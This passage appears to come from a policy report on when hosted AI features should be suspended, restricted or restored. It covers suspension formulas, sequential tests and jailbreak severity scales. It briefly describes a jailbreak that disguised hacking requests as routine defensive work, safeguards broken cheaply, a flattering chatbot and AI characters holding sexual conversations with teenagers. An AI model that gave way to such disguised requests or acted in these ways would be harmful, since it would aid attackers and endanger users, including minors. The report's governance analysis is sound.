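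Calvin's objection is strong, though a judge assessing a risk of mass deaths would be unlikely to ignore the deaths. The larger problem is that the court would need proof of imminent danger, which the government might not have until very late. The draft would help somewhat, because evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. But the developer could pay those evaluators, and they would not need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

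Anthropic had just been the target of such an order, so it had an obvious interest in making them difficult. Its concern may still be valid, since the government never published the evidence behind the June order. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section overriding state laws and has suggested that later proposals will deal with some of the other criticisms.

The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The bill would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with requirements that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim considers it stronger than Anthropic's draft, partly because it sets standards for evaluators. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment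 language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models during tests. The bill was still before Congress when Politico published Anthropic's draft.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that plans for AI kill switches don't specify who would use them, what they would shut off, or when. The two proposals name a decision-maker, but neither deals well with a serious fault that has not yet caused a disaster.

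### The argument for compulsion

The argument for compulsory withdrawal is that a maker will tend to wait longer than the public would want, so somebody else needs the power to make it act. The maker usually learns of a fault before anybody else, but it pays for only part of the harm, and it loses business if it withdraws a product while its rivals keep selling theirs.

#### Makers know first

Carmakers had received five times as many complaints as NHTSA when an investigation began. The gap is probably wider for hosted AI when the harm shows up only across many conversations.

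Outsiders can find faults before the maker does. Users discovered Gemini's inaccurate pictures, Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Austin's school district counted the Waymos that passed its buses. Makers may also have less data than people assume, because some business customers don't let them keep conversation records.

More importantly, this step in the argument is a stronger reason to require the maker to share information than to let the regulator give orders. If the maker knows much more than the regulator, the regulator is poorly placed to decide what to switch off. An order makes sense only once the regulator has learned enough of what the maker knows.

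#### Makers bear only part of the harm

Rupp and Taylor's *Supplemental Materials for “Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?”* model a carmaker that privately learns how likely its cars are to fail and recalls them only if this would save more in legal liability than the repairs would cost.

Suppose 100,000 cars have a fault that will cause a crash in one car in 1,000, and each crash does $200,000 of harm. The total harm is $20 million. If each repair costs $100, a recall costs $10 million and is worthwhile. But a maker that expects to pay for only 40 per cent of the harm would save only $8 million by recalling the cars, so it would lose $2 million overall.

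Repairing a hosted AI feature can cost very little, and switching it off costs almost nothing. But the company loses revenue while the feature is off, and for a popular model that loss can be enormous. The harm may also fall on people who have never been customers and so can't respond by cancelling a subscription. This was true of the women whose photographs Grok altered, and the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

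A company has more reason to withdraw a faulty product voluntarily when the fault mostly annoys paying customers, because it could lose their business. For example, when users mocked a version of OpenAI's chatbot for its flattery, OpenAI rolled it back without being ordered to. The case for compulsory withdrawal is therefore strongest when a product harms people who don't use it, or when users can't tell that it is harming them.

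#### The first to act loses

Mukherjee and colleagues found that the first carmaker to announce a recall suffers a larger fall in its share price than those that follow. Going first may hurt an AI company even more, because business customers can often switch to a rival's model by changing a few lines of code. But they can switch back as easily, and a company that can offer an older version may lose few customers. The penalty for going first should therefore be largest when the company has no good substitute for the withdrawn model.

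A company has less reason to withdraw a model voluntarily when rivals' models share the fault, as Anthropic found when it tested the Fable 5 exploit. Attackers can switch to a rival's model, so the company loses customers without making the public much safer. An authority can solve this problem by ordering every affected company to act at the same time. An order against only one company leaves the problem in place and treats that company unfairly.

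### The argument against compulsion

Regulators often know less about a model than its maker does, but they sometimes have expertise of their own. The think tank CEPA notes that both the US and Britain reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The US government had testers who knew the model, but it has published nothing to indicate that the June order followed from their findings. It may have had enough expertise and failed to use it properly.

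Opponents can also point to delays like those the Inspector General found at NHTSA. The Fable 5 order, by contrast, came within about a day of the phone call from Amazon's chief executive, but only because officials skipped most of the steps that would have tested their case. AI regulators need a fast procedure that still includes some of those steps.

Political influence can block a justified order or prompt an unjustified one. Singh's results suggest that a well-connected company can avoid a recall it deserves. The digital-rights group EFF fears that a government will punish a company it dislikes. It argues that the Trump administration generally reduced AI regulation but repeatedly singled out Anthropic. An adviser to the president has denied any such motive for the June order. The reasons for the order haven't been published, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

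Perhaps the most serious objection is that an order can rest on evidence nobody else can check. The government did not publish its June letter at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, said it was troubling for the rule of law that so few facts were known. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, argues that even if the government was right about the technical danger, the process was wrong because it had no trusted, standard way to assess the claim and choose a proportionate remedy.

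In the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and R Street's Adam Thierer warn that unexplained orders will make companies slow to release new models. Such orders might also make companies slow to share bad news. After what followed Amazon's report, the next company to find a jailbreak in a partner's product may hesitate to tell officials.

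#### How far safeguards answer these objections

Publishing the reasons for an order would ease much of the worry about secret evidence. A government can withhold the text of a jailbreak while stating what harm it fears, how likely it thinks the harm is and what would change its mind. EU market surveillance law, which applies to orders under Article 79, already requires authorities to state the exact grounds for a measure. They must also give the company at least ten working days to respond before acting, unless the matter is urgent.

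A right of appeal deters careless orders, but a company that wins its appeal can still lose its customers if the process takes months. The Kill Switch Act has this weakness, because an order stays in force while the company petitions against it. Letting every appeal suspend the order would be worse, since a dangerous product would return whenever its maker objected. A court hearing within days would be better than either.

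Independent testing helps with both ignorance and bias if the testers are competent and neither side controls the result. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before its return, belongs to the same department that had issued the order. Evaluators whom a developer chooses and pays have the opposite conflict of interest. A regulator could reduce both conflicts by keeping a list of licensed testers and assigning one to each case.

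None of these safeguards would make a reluctant regulator act. For that, the public needs to know what the maker knew and when.

### Designs that combine the two

A government can combine voluntary and compulsory withdrawal. It can make it more attractive for makers to withdraw a capability early and voluntarily, and order withdrawal only in emergencies or when a company refuses to act.

#### A duty to report when the maker first knew

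The proposal to publish the date a carmaker first learned of a defect would suit AI well. A hosted service can automatically record when staff opened a file on a fault or when a monitoring system raised an alarm. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. But the requirement covers only incidents, so a company could know about a serious weakness for a year without having to report it.

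A better rule would require the company to report a serious suspected fault, the date of the first internal warning, and the date it decided what to do. OpenAI could have supplied both dates for the GPT-4o update, whose testers had doubts before launch. The rule would have to distinguish warnings from confirmed faults, because otherwise a company with cautious testers would look worse than one whose testers never wrote anything down.

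#### Protection for makers who act early

Some managers delay a withdrawal because they fear it will look like an admission of fault. US federal courts limit this risk, since plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove that the product was defective. But this rule doesn't stop regulators from imposing fines or customers from leaving.

The Kill Switch Act would go a little further by requiring officials to consider, when setting a penalty, whether the company had voluntarily disclosed the violation and tried in good faith to comply. Minor violations corrected within 30 days wouldn't count. These provisions reward honesty about breaking the Act, but they offer nothing to a company that suspends a feature early and has broken no rule.

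Lawmakers could offer a company that voluntarily withdraws a faulty feature lower penalties if the fault later turns out to have been serious. They shouldn't protect the company from claims by people the fault has already injured, because it would then bear even less of the harm and have less reason to be careful. The lower penalties should also depend on prompt disclosure. Otherwise, a company could hide a fault for months, withdraw the feature a day before the regulator acted, and still qualify for them.

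#### Emergency orders that lapse

When a fault could do severe harm within hours, a regulator can't wait for a full hearing, and Anthropic's draft does not clearly provide for such a case. But an emergency order with no expiry date lets the regulator stop gathering evidence once the product is withdrawn. A sensible compromise is a short-term order that expires automatically unless the regulator justifies it to an independent judge.

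US courts have long used orders that lapse unless renewed. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause. An AI suspension that worked this way would end if the regulator did nothing, whereas under the Kill Switch Act the order stays in force until the regulator acts.

A 14-day limit would have shortened the export controls in the Fable 5 case by only four days. They began on 12 June, so they would have lapsed on 26 June instead of 30 June, when the government lifted them. The main benefit would have been requiring officials to show a judge their evidence or let the model return. Italy's data protection authority came close to this design with ChatGPT when it published conditions within two weeks of its emergency order.

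The limit would cause more trouble where a repair takes longer than two weeks, but even then it would do little to hinder a regulator with good evidence. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November 2026. A 14-day order would have expired on 25 November, and Waymo did not appear to have a final remedy even in early December. California could easily have justified an extension, because Waymo's cars had kept entering closed lanes after an earlier repair.

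Companies could withhold records until an emergency order expires, so the order should be extended by however long a company refuses a reasonable request for data. Regulators could also get around the time limit by issuing a new order each time the old one ends. A second order over the same fault should therefore require new evidence.

An emergency order should also be as narrow as the fault allows. The Kill Switch Act sensibly has the department consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities or move users to an earlier version, as well as shut it off. This closely resembles the graded plan that O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. If Anthropic had prepared a version of Fable 5 that sent all cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, officials worried about hacking could have asked for that on the Friday afternoon, and everyone else could have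 kept using the model.

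## How much evidence should be enough to suspend a feature

A company or government that can suspend an AI feature has to decide how likely a fault must be before it does so. O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to set triggers in advance for particular threats, each with a planned response. In one of their examples, the threat is that a model makes biological weapons easier to design. The trigger is demonstrable evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes similar skills to design. The company then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to customers whose work is critical to safety, and moves everyone else to the previous model. However, a company that waits for demonstrable evidence of a new pathogen may act too late.

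Most leading AI companies publish safety frameworks describing how they will handle severe risks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks to assess their models, but most other companies don't. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the frameworks a median score of 18 per cent, while a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. These scores cover much more than withdrawal. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", but the July 2026 version has no section with that title.

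The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models also leaves much to the companies that sign it. They write their own frameworks, including the triggers for evaluating a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the companies must judge whether a model's risks are acceptable before a release or major update, and reduce any that aren't. But a manager who receives a worrying report about a live feature also needs to know how strong a suspicion is enough to suspend it.

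### The break-even probability

Suppose a company receives a report of a fault and expects to know in T days whether it is real. A real fault would do H dollars of harm for each day the feature stays on. The feature is worth C dollars a day, and switching it off also costs K dollars once, for example because it breaks customers' applications. If p is the probability that the fault is real, leaving the feature on will do an average of p × H × T dollars of harm before the answer arrives. Suspending it will cost C × T + K, whether or not there is a fault. Suspension is therefore the better choice when

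p × H × T > C × T + K

Dividing both sides by H × T gives the suspension threshold:

p > (C + K/T) / H

As a hypothetical example, let H be $500,000, C $20,000, K $140,000 and T seven days. Spread over the week, the one-off cost K is $20,000 a day, so suspension costs $40,000 a day in total. Dividing that by H gives a threshold of 8 per cent. Above that threshold, the company should switch the feature off even if it is probably sound, because a missed fault would do more than 12 times as much harm as a false alarm.

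The threshold for suspension depends on how long the investigation will take. If engineers can finish in one day, it rises to 32 per cent, because a shutdown would cost $160,000 and prevent at most one day of harm. If they need 30 days, it falls to about 5 per cent. A slow investigation is therefore a reason to suspend on weaker evidence, although companies may be tempted to wait.

T is the time the company needs to find out whether the fault is real, not the time it needs to repair it. Google took six months to bring back Gemini's pictures of people, but it knew in the first week that the fault existed. The formula slightly overstates the threshold if a confirmed fault would force a shutdown anyway, because the company would then incur K sooner or later. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 8 to 7.7 per cent.

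### What a partial restriction changes

The company may be able to filter out the dangerous answers and leave the rest of the feature running. Suppose a filter would prevent 80 per cent of the harm, reduce the feature's value by 10 per cent and cost $14,000 to install. With one-off costs spread over the week, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Cost per day | Harm prevented per day if the fault is real |
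|---|---|---|
| Leave the feature on | $0 | $0 |
| Add a filter | $4,000 | $400,000 |
| Suspend the feature | $40,000 | $500,000 |

The filter is worth adding once the probability of a fault passes 1 per cent ($4,000 divided by $400,000). A full suspension costs $36,000 a day more than the filter and prevents another $100,000 of harm, so it makes sense only when that probability is above 36 per cent. A good filter therefore gives the company reason to act on much weaker evidence, but to wait for much stronger evidence before suspending the feature.

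This depends on how well the filter works. If it stops only 30 per cent of the harm, the threshold for a full suspension falls to about 10 per cent, close to where it was without a filter. A company that hasn't tested its filter shouldn't use it as a reason to keep the feature on.

### Where the formula can mislead

#### Harm that nobody can undo

When a feature might do permanent harm, such as causing a death, and better evidence is on its way, suspending it lets the company wait for that evidence before risking the harm. The company can restore the feature if the suspension turns out to be a mistake. But H should include only the harm that a suspension would prevent. If a model has already helped somebody write a computer virus, switching the model off won't delete the virus. A suspension can also do permanent harm itself, for example when a hospital has no substitute for the feature, and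 that harm belongs in C.

#### Very rare disasters

If a fault could do $1 billion of harm a day, the threshold in the example falls to 0.004 per cent, or 1 in 25,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that small to within a factor of ten. A company that applied the formula literally might have to suspend every powerful model on the day of its release.

A better approach is to look at how much the new evidence changes the probability of harm that the company accepted at launch. Evidence that would be just as likely to appear if the model were sound shouldn't change it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If skilled testers can do this to a leading model that quickly, the news that another model has been jailbroken is weak evidence of unusual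 danger, and what the jailbreak lets people do is more informative.

#### Losses that fall on other people

H has to include harm to everyone, not just to customers. If a company counts only the 40 per cent of the harm it expects to pay for, H in the example falls to $200,000 and the threshold rises from 8 to 20 per cent. Adding up dollars can also hide who is harmed. If millions of people enjoy an image editor a little, the total value of their enjoyment could outweigh severe distress to a few hundred women whose photographs it alters. Most people would not accept that trade, so serious harm to people who never agreed to the risk should count for more than its dollar value.

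#### Estimates from an interested party

The maker usually has the best data for estimating H and C, and the most to gain from errors that favour keeping the feature. If it halves H and doubles both C and K, the threshold for suspension rises from 8 to 32 per cent, though none of these changes would look outrageous on its own. Officials can set the threshold too low, since they may get the blame for a disaster but seldom for the lost benefits of a feature.

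The best protection against a self-serving threshold for suspension is to set the figures before launch, when nobody yet knows which answer will suit the company, and to have an outsider check them. The company can revise them later, but it should have to explain why.

### When to stop waiting

The formula treats suspension as a single decision, but evidence usually arrives piece by piece. *Optimal Decision Rules for Product Recalls* (Sezer and Haksöz, 2012) works out when a seller should stop waiting for more evidence and recall a product. In its model, a seller has just sold a batch of items, and there is a small chance that the whole batch is faulty. Faulty items wear out sooner on average. When an item wears out, its owner inspects it and may find the fault. If that happens, the seller must pay a large penalty for every item sold. Until then, the seller can recall the batch by refunding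 the purchase price, which is much smaller than the penalty.

The seller tracks a likelihood ratio, here the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault, given everything seen so far. The ratio jumps each time an item fails and falls gradually while none do. Sezer and Haksöz prove that the cheapest policy is to recall the batch as soon as the ratio crosses a threshold that changes with the number of items still in use.

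In the main example, the seller has sold 15 items at a price of 4, the penalty is 100 per item, and the initial chance of a fault is 1 per cent. Faulty items fail twice as fast as sound ones, and an inspection has a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault. Each failure followed by an inspection that finds nothing multiplies the odds of a fault by 1.8. The higher failure rate of faulty items would double the odds, but the clean inspection reduces that factor by a tenth.

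In one simulation with a faulty batch, the best policy was to recall only at the 11th failure. By then there was about a 70 per cent chance that an inspection had already exposed the fault. So when the seller starts out almost sure that the product is sound, even the best policy can be too late more often than not.

Both this model and the formula compare the expected losses from acting with those from failing to act. But Sezer and Haksöz count only the seller's own costs, so harm to customers affects the decision only if it leads to a penalty. If the expected penalty is smaller than the refund, the seller's best choice is never to recall the product, even when it is certain that the product is faulty. Sezer and Haksöz suggest that regulators could use such models to decide how large fines need to be.

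The paper's model also treats a recall as final. An AI company can bring a hosted feature back, so it has less reason to wait than the seller in the model does. The paper leaves for later work how often its policy would recall a sound batch. A company would want to know this before letting a similar rule switch off its product.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

A company monitoring a chatbot for harm usually counts incidents, such as conversations in which the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Suppose a chatbot that is working properly causes one such incident per million sessions and handles a million sessions a day. Chance alone will produce four or more incidents on about 2 per cent of days. If the company suspends the chatbot whenever it counts four or more in a day, it has a 44 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days and an 82 per cent chance within 90.

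Testing the total number of incidents since launch every day is practically certain to produce a false alarm if it continues long enough. An ordinary statistical test with a 5 per cent error rate keeps to that rate only if the data are tested once, and each further test adds another chance of a false alarm.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential test for factory quality control in the 1940s, and Sezer and Haksöz build on it. The company keeps a running score that compares two possible incident rates. Here, the expected rate is one incident per million sessions and the feared rate is five. Each incident is five times as likely at the feared rate, so it adds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.61, to the score. Every million sessions subtract 4, the difference between the two rates, because sessions without incidents are evidence for the lower rate.

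The company chooses its limits from the error rates it will tolerate. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of suspending a sound feature and a 10 per cent chance of clearing a faulty one, it suspends when the score reaches the logarithm of 0.90/0.05, which is 2.89. It clears the feature when the score falls to the logarithm of 0.10/0.95, which is −2.25. Starting from zero, the test works like this:

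| Incidents so far | Suspend if the latest came within | Clear if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 563,000 sessions |
| 1 | Never on one incident | 965,000 |
| 2 | 82,000 sessions | 1.37 million |
| 3 | 485,000 | 1.77 million |
| 4 | 887,000 | 2.17 million |

The company can check this score every minute without increasing the risk of a false alarm. A score of 2.89 means the incidents are 18 times as likely at the feared rate as at the expected rate. If the feature is sound, the chance that the score ever gets that high is at most 1 in 18, or 5.6 per cent, however long the test runs.

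The 5 and 10 per cent error rates are conventions, and the company can use the suspension threshold instead. If it thought there was a 1 per cent chance of a fault before the test, a score of 2.89 raises that to about 15 per cent. A score of 2.15 is enough to reach the 8 per cent threshold, so the company should suspend the feature somewhat sooner than it would under the conventional error rates.

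The test works best for investigating a particular suspicion or watching a new release. It would clear a sound chatbot about once every million sessions, and a company that restarted the test each time would face a new risk of a false alarm. The company therefore needs a stricter limit for permanent monitoring. It also needs one for monitoring 100 features at once, because a 5 per cent error rate would produce about five false alarms.

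The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, unlike Waymo's, which clustered in construction zones, and that the company detects them at a steady rate. News coverage can prompt users to report incidents they would previously have ignored, which raises the score even though the feature hasn't changed. If the true rate is about 2.5 per million, halfway between the rates under the two explanations, the test could favor either one.

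### Rating a jailbreak

Counting incidents works poorly for jailbreaks, because one technique can spread to thousands of attackers in a day. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it said the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, so companies didn't know which ones to fix first or governments when to act.

Anthropic then published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners in Project Glasswing. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

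- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The level is the sum of the four scores. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a simple database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

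If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it rates CJS-0 regardless of its other qualities. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous in combination with another. This rule prevents a company from lowering an inconvenient result, but it doesn't cover the company's earlier scoring of the capability gain. A score of zero at that step ends the process, so someone outside the company should check it.

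CNAS proposes somewhat different axes. It would consider how many topics a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how many people could reproduce the technique. It would also consider whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single answer, during long tasks that the model carries out by itself, which Anthropic's axes don't cover directly. CNAS wants government experts to reproduce an attack and try it on other companies' models before deciding on a response, which could range from a patch to cutting off public access.

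Neither proposal sets a score at which a feature should be suspended. Anthropic promises to start countermeasures immediately for the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but a useful trigger has to lead to suspension before the harm reaches that point.

### When every maker points to the others

For one company acting alone, it makes sense to compare the help a jailbreak gives attackers with what existing tools already offer. If attackers can get the same help from another model, withdrawing this one mostly inconveniences honest users. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also considers safety frameworks especially valuable where a model does more than replace an equally effective tool. But if every company reasons this way, perhaps none will ever act on a danger they all share.

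Suppose ten models have the same fault and together enable $5 million of harm a day, and suspending any one of them costs $40,000 a day. If one company acts alone, most attackers switch to another model, so the suspension prevents only $50,000 of harm a day and the company's threshold is 80 per cent. If all ten act together, they spend $400,000 a day to prevent $5 million of harm, and the threshold is 8 per cent. When the probability lies between those thresholds, each company is right not to act alone, even though all ten should act together.

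Companies have written this reasoning into their policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks compared their risks with those of competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It promised to do so only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and said it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Meta's most serious category covered only threats that wouldn't occur without its particular model.

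Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably, because they know little about their rivals' safeguards. Some harms, such as those from bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a rival's faulty chatbot doesn't justify offering another. Even with accurate comparisons, safety standards could decline through a series of small steps that each look harmless. The EU's code doesn't clearly prevent this. It appears to let companies compare themselves with openly available models when deciding how well to protect a model from theft, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may do so for other safeguards.

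A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, objects that there are only three to ten leading developers, so one company's share of the total risk is at least about a tenth. That share is still unacceptable if the total is a serious chance of human extinction. The post adds that if ten companies each add 1 per cent to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10 per cent.

The choice of baseline matters too. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that companies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available. With the second baseline, each unsafe release makes the next one look safer by comparison. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported tests of four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable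 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but testers broke those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. If the weakest model sets the baseline, any company can point to that model's poor safeguards to excuse its own.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, proposes a minimum standard built from defences that some developers already use. Fixing the minimum would stop the baseline from drifting. A company that finds a shared fault should also have to tell its rivals and a regulator, so that the regulator can arrange for everyone to act together. The comparison with other models would then help decide which companies have to act, but it wouldn't excuse them all from acting.

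### A proposed suspension table

The table below is this report's own proposal, and no company or regulator has adopted it. It classifies faults by severity, as NHTSA's ratings do, and also by the strength of the evidence. Each combination has an action and a deadline, which runs from the time the maker receives the evidence.

| Severity | Credible report | Reproduced fault | Measured rate above the agreed limit |
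|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor:** a nuisance that is easily put right | Try to reproduce it within 30 days | Fix it within 60 days | Restrict or roll back within 14 days |
| **Moderate:** financial loss, distress or damage to a reputation | Try to reproduce it within 7 days | Warn users and restrict the affected use within 7 days | Suspend the feature within 3 days |
| **Severe:** death, serious injury or sexual exploitation | Restrict the affected use within 3 days, while testing | Suspend the feature for the people at risk within 24 hours | Suspend it for everyone within 24 hours |
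| **Catastrophic:** many deaths or the failure of vital services | Limit the capability to vetted users within 24 hours | Suspend it for everyone within 1 hour | Suspend it for everyone automatically |

A credible report contains enough detail for someone else to try to reproduce the fault. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, which Anthropic disputed, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A claim like that would be credible only if the hacker shared the method. A fault is reproduced when the maker or an independent tester makes it happen again under conditions that real users or attackers would meet. The agreed limit is the rate of harm the maker accepted before launch, and a sequential test can show whether the feature has exceeded it.

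The table follows from the formula, with severity determining H and the strength of the evidence determining the probability of a fault. In the earlier example, a report with a 5 per cent chance of being right falls below the 8 per cent threshold, so the company keeps the feature on while it investigates. If the fault would do ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 0.8 per cent and the same report justifies a restriction. Case reports should be enough to act on when the harm is severe, as they are for drug regulators. The deadlines are a matter of judgement, but they are realistic for hosted AI. Waymo restricted driving near floods on the day of the incident, and OpenAI began correcting GPT-4o within about three days.

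A few rules would have to accompany the table:

- If a deadline passes and the maker still doesn't know whether the fault is real, it takes the action anyway. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts works in much the same way.
- The maker may use a narrower measure if tests show that it removes the danger. If it can't put a required restriction in place in time, it suspends the feature.
- Before anyone has reproduced a fault, its severity is the worst harm that the report makes plausible, not the worst that anyone can imagine.
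- A fault that rival models share stays in the same row, and the maker also informs the rivals and a regulator.
- The maker may depart from the table only by publishing a calculation that uses the values of H and C agreed before launch.

Without the last rule, the severe row could be far too strict. Testers can probably get any large chatbot to occasionally give dangerous medical advice. Suspending the health features of every chatbot within 24 hours might do more harm than good, and a company should be able to show that with figures.

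#### Fable 5

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 was a credible report, but Anthropic and the government would probably have disagreed about how serious the fault was. Amazon's researchers had obtained a list of software weaknesses and one working exploit, which suggests a severe fault at most. Officials who believed the jailbreak exposed the model's full hacking abilities would have called it catastrophic.

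The table would have required a restriction in either case, within three days or 24 hours. Sending all cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 would have met this requirement, but it would have been hard to do because the jailbreak disguised requests as routine defensive work. To catch them, Anthropic would also have had to block many ordinary programming requests, including secure coding and fixing simple flaws, which it counts as harmless. If it couldn't do this in time, it would have had to suspend Fable 5.

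The restriction would probably have been short. Once Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce everything in Amazon's report, and an outsider had checked this, the fault would have dropped to the minor row. Anthropic would then have had 60 days to improve its classifier while Fable 5 ran normally. The table therefore supports the officials' view that Anthropic should have acted quickly, but not a shutdown of more than two weeks.

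#### Meta's characters for teenagers

Reports that Meta's AI characters had sexual conversations with teenagers, and that chatbots discussed suicide with them, belong in the severe row. Meta's internal rules, which Reuters revealed in August 2025, allowed "sensual" conversations with underage users, and this was at least as convincing as a reproduced fault. Under the table, Meta would have had 24 hours to suspend the characters for teenagers, but it took another five months to announce the suspension.

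Meta restricted sensitive conversations in the meantime, but by the standard in the table, that would have been enough only if tests had shown that the restrictions worked. Even if Meta didn't know which accounts belonged to teenagers, it could have started the suspension with teenagers who had given their real age and added others as it identified them. Those teenagers would have lost little, since they could still use Meta's AI assistant, so even a modest probability of continuing harm would have justified the suspension.

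## What should be shown before a withdrawn feature returns

Google, Apple and Meta suspended features without saying what test result would bring them back, and most governments that ordered withdrawals were no clearer. Drug regulators have sometimes had to justify a return in much more detail. Two American medicines and a COVID-19 vaccine returned to use after injuring people, and the records show what regulators knew at the time and what happened to patients afterwards.

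### Natalizumab

Natalizumab (Tysabri), an antibody for multiple sclerosis, cut relapses by 67 per cent in trials, according to *Updates and advances in multiple sclerosis neurotherapeutics*. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Its maker, Biogen, withdrew it three months later because three trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables.

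FDA let natalizumab return in June 2006 because a re-examination of the trial patients had found no further cases of PML, according to the agency's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. FDA staff still called the risk "not well quantified", but all 12 of the agency's outside advisers voted for the return, Psychiatric Times reported. Five opposed making it a first treatment.

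Nobody had made the drug safer. The FDA admitted that it couldn't predict who would get PML and didn't know whether longer treatment raised the risk. It also acknowledged that more patients would die (FDAnews, 2006). It relied on a closed prescribing programme called TOUCH. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only for enrolled patients whom other treatments had harmed or failed to help. Each patient had a brain scan before the first dose and regular check-ups afterwards.

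In 2006, the estimated risk of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy from natalizumab was 1 per 1,000 patients. Three years later, Biogen put it at 0.12 per 1,000, as *Practical Neurology* reported. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* counts 42 cases by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015. In *Updated Incidence of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Giovannoni, Kappos and colleagues give a rate of 4.08 per 1,000 among the 202,390 patients treated by 2019. That is about 825 cases, at four times the rate estimated in 2006.

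Three cases were too few to estimate the rate reliably, and chance alone could have made the first estimate almost three times too low. The larger problem was that the risk rises with the length of treatment, especially after two years, and in 2009 many patients probably hadn't taken the drug for that long. A good early record can't rule out a fault that takes years to appear. The same would be true of a chatbot that gradually made some users more dependent on it.

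A blood test for antibodies to the virus that causes PML became available in 2012, six years after the drug's return, and helped doctors distinguish patients at high risk from those at low risk. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (2025) puts the risk at 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative, and at 1 in 113 for those with high antibody levels after two to four years of treatment. Yet TOUCH didn't make the test compulsory. Avasarala, Levy and colleagues (2016), in *The TOUCH program and natalizumab*, called this a fundamental flaw, though they didn't know whether any of the 635 cases reported by then had involved an untested patient.

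The worldwide rate levelled off in 2016, and Giovannoni and colleagues attribute this to better patient selection. Their study had Biogen's support and no data on individual patients' antibodies, so it can't prove that explanation. A rate per patient ever treated can also flatten because many new patients have started. But the rate fell among patients who had received the same number of doses too, which is harder to explain that way.

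In the United States, where TOUCH operates, the rate of PML was about 2.1 per 1,000 in 2023, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024). The worldwide rate a few months later was 3.43. The closed programme may have helped lower the US rate, but American doctors may also treat different patients or treat them for less time.

### Alosetron

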